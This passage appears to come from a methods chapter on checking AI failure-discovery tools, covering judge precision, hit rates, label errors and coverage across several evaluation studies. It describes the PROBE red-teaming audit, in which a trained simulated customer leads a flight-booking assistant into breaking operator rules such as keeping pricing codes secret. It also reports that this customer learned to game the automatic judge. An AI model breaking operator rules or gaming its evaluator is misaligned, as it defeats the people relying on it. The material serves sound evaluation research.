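Most discovery tools start from errors that an automatic judge reported, so the judge's false alarms can end up in the slices. Several teams that study language models have asked people whether they agree with such reports. The judge's precision, the share of its reported errors that people confirm, depends on how often the model errs as well as on the judge:

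precision = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

The base rate b is the share of all outputs that are wrong. The detection rate d is the share of wrong outputs that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of correct outputs that it flags. The table shows the judge's precision when d is 90 percent.

| Base rate of errors | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 20% | False-alarm rate 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
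| 2% | 27% | 8% | 2% |
| 20% | 82% | 53% | 24% |
| 50% | 95% | 82% | 55% |

A precision figure therefore doesn't carry over from one model to another. If developers fix most of a model's errors, a larger share of the judge's remaining reports will be false, even though the judge hasn't changed. Precision also varies between slices of the same data and is lowest on inputs the model handles well. This is one reason correcting a judge's error rates requires a separate expert sample for each slice.

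### The PROBE audit of a flight-booking agent

The 24 percent in the table is close to a real result from *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). *PROBE* trained a small language model to pose as a customer of a flight-booking assistant and lead it into breaking its operator's rules. The assistant is also a language model, with eight tools for tasks such as searching for and booking flights. Programs check 16 of the 20 rules, for example by looking up whether the assistant booked a flight to a forbidden destination. During training, a language model helped to judge the other four, which require the assistant to mention upgrades, suggest a return flight, get explicit confirmation before it changes a booking, and keep internal pricing codes secret.

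Two of the researchers independently labelled 208 cases involving these four rules. They disagreed on one, which left 207 to compare with the judge's verdicts.

| | Humans saw a violation | Humans saw no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged a violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge flagged nothing | 4 | 44 |

The judge flagged 77 percent of the cases and the humans 20 percent. It caught 38 of the 42 real violations, a detection rate of 90 percent, but it also flagged 121 of the 165 harmless cases, a false-alarm rate of 73 percent. With a base rate of 0.203, the formula gives

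0.203 × 0.905 / (0.203 × 0.905 + 0.797 × 0.733) = 0.24

which matches the direct count of 38 confirmed reports out of 159. A judge that flagged every case would have had a precision of 20 percent, so this judge's flags carried very little information. Its kappa with the humans was 0.08.

Repeating the judge's calls would not have exposed its errors, because repeated calls gave the same label more than 90 percent of the time on 50 other conversations.

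Its precision was 65 percent on the rule about upgrades, 18 percent on internal pricing, 12 percent on return flights and zero on confirmation. The zero matters most because the researchers rate the confirmation rule as critical. It probably reflects a very low base rate of violations, since the assistant can break this rule only by making or changing a booking without asking, and it rarely reached the booking stage. In 50 test conversations with one of the trained customers, it made 461 flight searches, put six flights on hold and booked three.

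Training the simulated customer against the judge made false alarms more common. Under one of the three training methods, the number of flagged confirmation violations rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a program that checked the tool calls confirmed none of them. The simulated customer had learned to produce conversations that the judge wrongly flagged. This is over-optimization, as in the topic search guided by MetricX.

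Even so, the study's main result barely changed when Mishra and colleagues replaced the judge with programs for all 20 rules. They score each simulated customer by how many of the rules it gets the assistant to break at least once in 50 conversations. With the programs, the best score fell from 12 rules to 11, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. One genuine violation is enough for a rule to count, so further false alarms on that rule don't change the score, whereas every false alarm would raise a hit rate.

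The programs may miss violations that depend on the meaning of a sentence. Human agreement may also have been near-perfect partly because both annotators helped write the study and knew the rules well.

### ProbeLLM: questions with a reference answer

The PROBE judge had to decide whether a conversation broke a rule. A judge has an easier task when it only compares an answer with one already known to be correct. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, restrict their search for failures to questions of this kind. Their tool, ProbeLLM, starts from benchmark questions that the model under test got wrong and builds a tree of new ones:

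1. The program chooses between a broad search, which looks for topics unlike those already covered, and a local search, which varies an existing question.
2. It picks a question in the tree to build on.
3. A second language model writes a new question and works out the reference answer, with the help of web search and a Python interpreter.
4. The model under test answers, and a judge compares its answer with the reference.
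5. The program records the result for every question on the path that led to the new one.

In step 2, the program works down the tree from the top, choosing at each level the question with the highest value of

failure rate of the questions built on it + β × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of times the program has built on the parent question or its descendants, n is the same number for the question itself, and β sets how strongly the search favors neglected questions. Like the topic search, ProbeLLM thus treats the choice as a bandit problem.

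ProbeLLM then groups the failures into "failure modes", its term for failure slices. A language model describes what went wrong in each answer, and ProbeLLM clusters the failures using both the question and that description. To describe a cluster, a language model reads a few typical failures and a few from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. Discovered slices tend to leave out successes, and these pairs partly make up for that.

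Five annotators, four of them PhD students and one an undergraduate, all in computer science, checked the results. Each of them rated every item.

| What the annotators checked | Result |
|---|---|
| The question has an answer | 93.6% |
| The question is unambiguous | 96.4% |
| The reference answer is correct | 93.6% |
| The judge's verdict is correct | 100% |
| Annotators spot the failure that came from another cluster | 93.3% (chance: 20%) |
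| The description is faithful to the failures | 4.3 out of 5 |
| The description is specific | 4.4 out of 5 |
| The description is useful for diagnosis | 4.5 out of 5 |

Huang and colleagues don't say how many items these results cover, so the judge's perfect score could come from a small sample. Even a perfect judge would mark a correct answer as a failure when the reference answer is wrong. In the search that started from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36 percent of the questions. If 6.4 percent of the reference answers were wrong and the model answered those questions correctly, about 18 percent of its reported failures would be false. The search could raise this share because it returns to questions whose variants keep producing failures, and an error in a reference answer may well affect the variants too.

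The annotators may also have overlooked some wrong reference answers. One of the clusters for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialized topic in spectroscopy. Computer science students can check that the evidence on their screen supports the reference answer, but they are less likely to notice that the evidence is wrong or irrelevant.

The description ratings provide little evidence about new errors because annotators compared each description only with failures already in its cluster. In the Johnson study, a good fit also did not guarantee that a description was correct. Testing prediction would require new questions written from the description alone, along with a comparison group of equally hard questions.

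### Specification probes and an independent audit

*Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) looks for failures in documents instead of in a model's answers. A company that replaces an old program often works from a specification recovered from the code, and a mistake in the specification can end up in the new software. In the paper's method, a language model writes questions about the program's behavior, with reference answers taken from the code. The model then answers each question from the specification alone, and a separate call compares the two answers. If the code gives a 15 percent discount on an order of exactly 1,000 and the specification implies 20 percent, the method reports a contradiction. If the specification doesn't mention the discount, it reports a gap.

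A human reviewer agreed closely with the model on the simplest comparisons, in which the model phrased the same facts twice and decided whether the two versions were equivalent. Without seeing the model's decisions, the reviewer reached the same answer on 48 of 50 pairs that the model had called equivalent and on all three that it had called different.

Agreement was lower on the verdicts that matter for finding defects. An expert checked 120 verdicts on the specifications of a public credit-card application against its source code and found 93 (78 percent) correct, although 119 of the 120 reference answers were right. The expert could see an AI system's assessments, which may have raised the agreement, just as visible marks swayed some translators in the experiment by Riley and colleagues.

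A wrong reference answer can do more damage than a false entry on a list of failures, because a language model rewrites the specification to remove the reported failures. In one case, the specification correctly stated that leaving the administration menu takes the user to the sign-on screen. The reference answer was the previous screen, because it was based on a shared routine and left out what the program does just before calling that routine. The model changed the requirement to match the wrong answer, and the specification's measured accuracy went up. The expert checked 30 edits and found that five introduced incorrect claims.

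Specialists also disagreed about what counts as a failure. A panel of five reviewed 24 reported defects after a model had screened out suspect ones. A majority confirmed 15 and rejected seven, and the panel tied on two. The panel unanimously confirmed six of the seven defects about data and business rules but split on reports about navigation and screens. Whether a missing screen message is a defect depends on whether the new software is supposed to keep the old screens. If nobody has decided that, the precision of the reports has no definite value.

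In these checks, people reacted to verdicts that the method had already produced. For a different, industrial system, Erata and colleagues compared the method with professional analysts who had reviewed the requirements independently. The analysts had flagged 43 requirements, and the method's failed questions cited 33 of them (77 percent). Failed questions also cited 374 of the 829 requirements that the analysts had not flagged (45 percent). This 32-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001), so the method concentrates on requirements that professionals consider faulty.

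The 45 percent would be a false-positive rate only if all 829 of those requirements were sound. But the analysts had not tried to find every defect, and the comparison used incomplete excerpts of the documents. If they overlooked 200 faulty requirements, and the method cited 77 percent of those as well (154), the remaining 220 citations would fall on 629 sound requirements, a false-positive rate of 35 percent. The method's precision is also probably higher than 8 percent (33 out of 407), since some of the other 374 citations are likely to point to real defects.

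Analysts could measure the method's false-positive rate by reviewing a random sample of the 829 requirements, both cited and uncited, without knowing which ones the method had cited. The rate would be the number of sound requirements the method had cited divided by the number of sound requirements in the sample.

### Checks on samples with unusually many errors

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) tested reports of security flaws. Its tool, Creed, has a language model infer what a programmer assumed when writing a function, then look for conditions under which the assumption fails. For example, one login function gives the same error message for an unknown user and a wrong password, to keep attackers from finding out who has an account. But it does extra work when the user exists, so an attacker could tell the two cases apart by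 timing the response.

The researchers ran Creed on 50 functions with known vulnerabilities. It produced 310 reports and correctly explained 39 of the 50 known flaws. They also inspected the first report for each function by hand and confirmed 37 of these 50 reports, a precision of 74 percent. Of the 37, 23 described the known flaw and 14 described other real flaws, 11 of which developers had already patched. Most of the 13 false reports described a danger that code elsewhere in the program prevented.

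That precision was measured on functions that all contained at least one real flaw. Most functions in an ordinary program probably contain none, so a larger share of the reports would be false. Liu and Böhme also ran Creed on the repaired version of each function, and it still reported the known flaw in 6 of the 50.

They also had to check the labels. They took their functions from a public collection of security fixes and kept only those that a fix had clearly targeted. They read 60 of these and found that 10 (17 percent) did not contain the flaw. If those functions had stayed in the test, a tool that correctly reported nothing would have appeared to miss a vulnerability. Label errors can be even more common among a model's apparent mistakes. A radiologist traced about a third of the X-ray classifier's apparent mistakes to wrong labels.

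*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) comes closer to a test of prediction. The researchers gave two small language models 5,694 risky prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench and collected five responses to each prompt. With Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no unsafe response. When the researchers generated 150 new responses to every prompt, 790 of those 4,923 (16 percent) produced at least one unsafe response. Five responses per prompt were enough to measure the overall share of unsafe responses, which was 7.5 percent both times, but not to find all the prompts that can fail.

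To choose prompts for the extra testing, they trained a classifier on the five-response results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The classifier scored each prompt without training on results from other prompts with the same intent. The table shows how many prompts later failed.

| Model | Highest-ranked tenth | All other prompts | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.8% | 13.3% | 27.5 points |
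| Gemma 3n E4B | 7.1% | 3.4% | 3.7 points |

For Qwen, simply ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did almost as well as the classifier. The study has new outputs and a comparison group, but the prompts were not new, and the highest-ranked ones may not share a property that anyone could name. The study also relied on an automatic judge, GPT-4o mini, to decide which responses were unsafe.

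One author scored 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with 80 percent of them. The author confirmed 73 of the judge's 90 flags (81 percent precision) and found 23 unsafe responses that the judge had missed, so the judge detected 76 percent of the unsafe responses. The judge had flagged all 17 false alarms for failing to refuse a harmful task. The author confirmed all 12 responses that the judge had labelled as containing harmful material.

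These rates can't all apply to the full experiment, because the checked sample held far more flagged responses than a random one would. The judge flagged 45 percent of the responses in the sample, but 7.5 percent of Qwen's responses overall and 0.6 percent of Gemma's. It flagged 17 of the sample's 104 safe responses, or 16 percent. Its false-alarm rate in the full runs must have been much lower, because it flagged less than 16 percent of all responses there, safe or unsafe.

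The precision of 81 percent may hold for the full runs if the 90 flagged responses were typical of all flagged responses. The detection rate is much less certain. Of the 110 unflagged responses in the sample, 21 percent were unsafe. If only 2 percent of the unflagged responses in the full runs were unsafe, the judge would have missed about a quarter of Qwen's unsafe responses and about four fifths of Gemma's.

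Even rare false alarms matter when one flag in 150 responses is enough to count a prompt as a failure. If the judge wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand, it will count 14 percent of prompts as failures even when all their responses are safe (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰). That is nearly as high as the 16 percent that Broadwater and Broadwater found for Qwen. They found 3.8 percent for Gemma, so the judge's false-alarm rate on Gemma's responses must have been lower than one in a thousand for most prompts.

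False alarms could also inflate the lift. The classifier learned from the same judge's flags, so it may have learned which prompts produce responses that the judge wrongly flags. To measure this, people could read every flagged response to 100 of Qwen's 790 late-failing prompts, with 50 chosen at random from the highest-ranked tenth and 50 from the rest, and compare how many failures they confirm in each group.

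## What a low or a high hit rate shows about a discovery method

A hit rate of 30 percent is a strong result if the system errs on 5 percent of other inputs, but it shows no benefit if the system errs on 30 percent of them. Even a very low hit rate can be a success if the rate without the method is lower. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that questions AI meeting assistants about a transcript and uses earlier scores to decide what kind of question to ask next. An automatic judge, which saw only the transcript, the question and the answer, reported failures on 7.1 percent of the questions, more than double the 2.9 percent it reported when the program chose the kinds of question at random.

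The hit rate also depends on the model under test. Over 20 transcripts, the same program found failures on 5.2 percent of its questions to GPT-5.2-chat and 15.3 percent of those to the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. Two discovery methods can be compared fairly only if both search the same model.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A tool flags a slice, and the team measures four error rates:

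| Who judged | Which examples | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic judge | Discovery data | 50% |
| Automatic judge | Fresh examples from the slice | 35% |
| Experts | The same fresh examples | 28% |
| Experts | Comparison group | 20% |

The slice's apparent lift is 30 points (50 − 20). The error rate falls by 15 points when the same judge scores fresh examples, so that part of the lift came from selection. It falls by another 7 points when experts replace the judge, because the judge had marked some correct outputs as errors. The real lift is the remaining 8 points, about a quarter of the apparent lift.

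The 7 points are the judge's false alarms minus the errors it missed. If the experts found missed errors in 3 percent of the examples, then the false alarms covered 10 percent. The calculation also compares the judge's rates with the experts' 20 percent for the comparison group. If the judge had scored that group and overstated its errors by 7 points too, it would have reported 27 percent there and a lift of 8 points on fresh data, the same lift the experts found.

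With 200 examples in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 8-point lift would run from just below zero to 16. The team would need about 440 examples per group for an 80 percent chance of showing that a lift of this size is above zero.

### Why a hit rate can be low

Comparing the hit rates at each step narrows down the cause of a drop. If the rate falls while the same judge is scoring, the problem is in the selection, the description, the new examples or the model. If it falls when experts replace the judge, the judge and the experts disagree about the outputs.

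| Possible cause | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Chance inflated the rate at discovery | The same judge scores held-out data from the original source |
| The developer updated the model | The team runs the current version on the original inputs |
| The description is wrong | The team tests another reader's description of the same slice |
| The fresh examples miss the slice | People who haven't seen the outputs decide which examples fit |
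| The judge reported errors that weren't there | Experts rate the original flagged outputs without seeing the judge's marks |
| The experts apply a stricter standard | The judge scores the outputs again under the experts' instructions |

Descriptions of failures are often wrong even when the failures are real. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), two annotators sorted 300 failed answers into six types without seeing the labels assigned by automatic rules. The rules matched the final human label only 51 percent of the time. The annotators disagreed with each other on 87 of the 300, so some failures were hard to classify. Still, a team that collected new questions to fit the automatic labels would often have tested the wrong weakness.

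Differences in wording can cause judge errors. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes a manual check of the 81 lowest-scoring outputs among 1,500 test cases. A substantial fraction were not failures. The model had phrased the repair differently from the reference answer, or described it in more or less detail.

False alarms by the judge are harder to tell apart from a stricter standard among the experts, because in both cases the experts reject what the judge reported. Beesetty (2026) found a way to separate them in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, which studied a failure where a model notices a detail of a mathematics problem and then drops or misuses it. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, reported this failure in 66 percent of 142 wrong answers, while native speakers of the languages concerned reported it in 37 percent. Either the judge was wrong or the category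 was too vague for anyone to apply.

Beesetty then had a second native speaker for each language label the same answers. The two sets of human labels agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.66), so people could apply the category consistently, but neither set agreed with the judge much more than chance would produce (below 0.10). Beesetty then gave the judge model the instructions that the people had used, which defined the failure more narrowly. On the 106 answers that everyone could classify, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Most of the disagreement came from the judge's original instructions, which a team could fix without changing the judge model or the slice.

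### Why a hit rate can be high

Some inputs are hard for every system. Khairy and colleagues tested five models on the 1,047 questions that their three assistants had failed, and all five models failed 124 of them. They attribute these failures to the transcripts rather than to any one model. That is plausible, but the same judge scored all the answers, so a question it misunderstood could also look like one that every model failed.

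Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in images when they compared the worst tenth of slices for different models. On average, the models shared 86 percent of their worst slices in object detection, 73 percent in pose estimation and 31 percent in image classification. Two random tenths would share about 10 percent. A slice that is hard for every model is still a good reason to warn users, but the team learns little from it about the model they set out to test. To find out whether a slice is hard in general or mainly for their model, the team can run the inputs through unrelated systems and ask professionals to do the task themselves.

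Broken inputs produce even higher hit rates. In one of Beesetty's problems, a man's dogs have 13 puppies each "with spots", and the correct answer is that 89 percent of all the puppies are spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots", which changed the correct answer to 11 percent. All twelve models in the main comparison scored zero on the problems with this defect. Human reviewers didn't catch it at first because they judged answers against the reference. The Bengali reviewer marked all 31 answers wrong, so the hit rate was 100 percent even though no model could have reached the reference answer from the translated text.

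Well-known benchmarks have defects like this too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI models, had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. As with untranslatable texts, experts should check the input and any reference answer before they see the model's output.

A warning sign that takes less work to check is a question that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this pattern in the answers of 114 models. For each question, they fitted one curve in which the strongest models reach the reference answer and another in which the strongest models never do, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. A language model judged 81 percent of the flagged questions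 to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Because a model made these judgments, the exact percentages are less certain than the large gap between them.

A high hit rate can also occur because evaluators know which inputs are supposed to fail and look harder for errors there. If the original evaluation wasn't blinded, a second group can judge a random sample of the same outputs, mixed with comparison items, without being told which are which. A smaller lift over the comparison items would suggest that the first group's expectations had raised it.

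Finally, a slice can be so narrow that it only restates known errors. The slice "sentences that define battery as unlawful contact" might have a hit rate near 100 percent, but the team would learn almost nothing new because the fresh examples would be close copies of the sentence that revealed the problem.

A narrow description can also hide a broader weakness. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that fails on all zebras while the tool reports "zebras with people". The model's failures on new photographs of zebras with people would confirm the slice, and the team might then collect the wrong training data. The team can check for this by dropping one condition at a time and measuring the lift again. If the model fails just as often on zebras without people, the presence of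 people is irrelevant to the failure.

### One slice and the whole method

A confirmed slice is evidence about that slice. To judge the method that found it, a team has to test many of its slices, because some will be real and others won't. If the true lifts vary between slices with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the method's average lift is roughly

√[s² / k + p(1 − p) / N]

where k is the number of slices tested, N is the total number of examples judged from them and p is the typical error rate. The formula leaves out the comparison group's own uncertainty.

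Suppose the true error rates of a method's slices average 28 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the team can judge 1,200 examples. Judging 200 examples from each of 6 slices estimates the average error rate with a standard error of 4.3 points, while judging 20 from each of 60 slices reduces it to 1.8. The second plan is much better for assessing the method, but it can't confirm individual slices, because each slice's error rate would have a standard error of 10 points.

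The team should draw slices at random from the tool's whole ranked list, because testing only the top five would show only how good those five are. If slices near the bottom have as much lift as those near the top, the ranking is useless. If their lift is near zero, users can stop reading before they reach them.

The method also needs to be compared with a simple baseline. In a test on five transcripts, Khairy and colleagues had a language model write all 200 questions at once, with no feedback from earlier answers. This simpler method found failures on 4.5 percent of the questions. The full search's failure rate was 4.2 percentage points higher than that of random choice, but only 2.6 points higher than that of the simpler method. Johnson and colleagues used random errors as the baseline in their study.

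### Missed failures

A hit rate covers only the slices that a method reports, so a method can have a high hit rate and still miss most of a model's weaknesses. To measure both the hit rate and the share of weaknesses found, Plumb and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers to fail on known groups of artificial images, such as those with particular combinations of shapes and colors. Each classifier had one to three of these weaknesses and almost no others.

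| Method | Weaknesses found | Reported slices that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% |

Nearly all of Barlow's slices were real, but it missed more than half of the weaknesses. A team that looked only at the last column would choose Barlow over Spotlight, even though Spotlight found almost twice as many weaknesses. The last column also makes the methods look somewhat better than they are, because it leaves out classifiers on which a method found nothing.

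All four methods did worse on photographs, even under looser criteria. PlaneSpot found 48 percent of the planted weaknesses and Barlow found 9 percent. The researchers could not calculate the share of false slices for photographs, because the classifiers may also have had unplanted weaknesses.

Searches for faulty benchmark questions can also have high precision and still miss many faults. Land and Bikel flagged 874 of about 19,200 questions, and 81 percent of these, or roughly 710, were faulty. But about 3 percent of the other 18,300 were also faulty, which adds roughly 550, so their method missed about four in ten of the faulty questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, also used patterns in models' answers to flag questions, and experts confirmed up to 84 percent of the flags. On a mathematics benchmark with 88 known faulty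 questions out of 997, no single method of theirs found all 88.

To estimate coverage, a team needs experts to judge a random sample of all inputs and then counts how many of the errors fall inside a reported slice. In the invented example, if the slice made up 5 percent of the inputs, it would contain only about 7 percent of the system's errors, so users would hardly notice if the team fixed them all.

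### Several slices with one cause

The number of confirmed slices can also exaggerate what a method has found. HiBug2, the tool by Chen and colleagues, reported 11,357 weak slices for the smallest of four pose-estimation models and 2,053 for the largest. Each slice is a combination of three tags, so one difficult image can belong to many slices.

Chen and colleagues tested whether such slices are separate faults. They took a classifier that did badly on white, sitting teddy bears, trained it further on 20 new images of that kind, and measured its accuracy on three groups of validation images.

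| Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Slices that share one of those tags | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Slices that share neither tag | 82.9% | 79.1% |

Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on the overlapping slices and fell on the others, and Chen and colleagues conclude that error slices "are not distinct bugs". Their evidence is weak because they repaired only one slice, the gain was small, and the overlapping slices were no less accurate than the others to begin with. But the general point is sound, and the five long-chain patterns in *Measurement Under Selection* are a clearer example.

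It is risky to use the number of slices to measure how varied a model's failures are. Huang and colleagues found that models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures (a correlation of 0.86) and inferred that their failures were more diverse. But a clustering algorithm may split a larger set of failures into more groups even if they share a cause. Clustering the same number of failures from each model would rule out that explanation.

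The simplest check for two overlapping slices is to remove their shared examples from both and measure each slice's lift again. If white teddy bears are no longer a problem once the sitting ones are removed, the team has one fault to fix instead of two.
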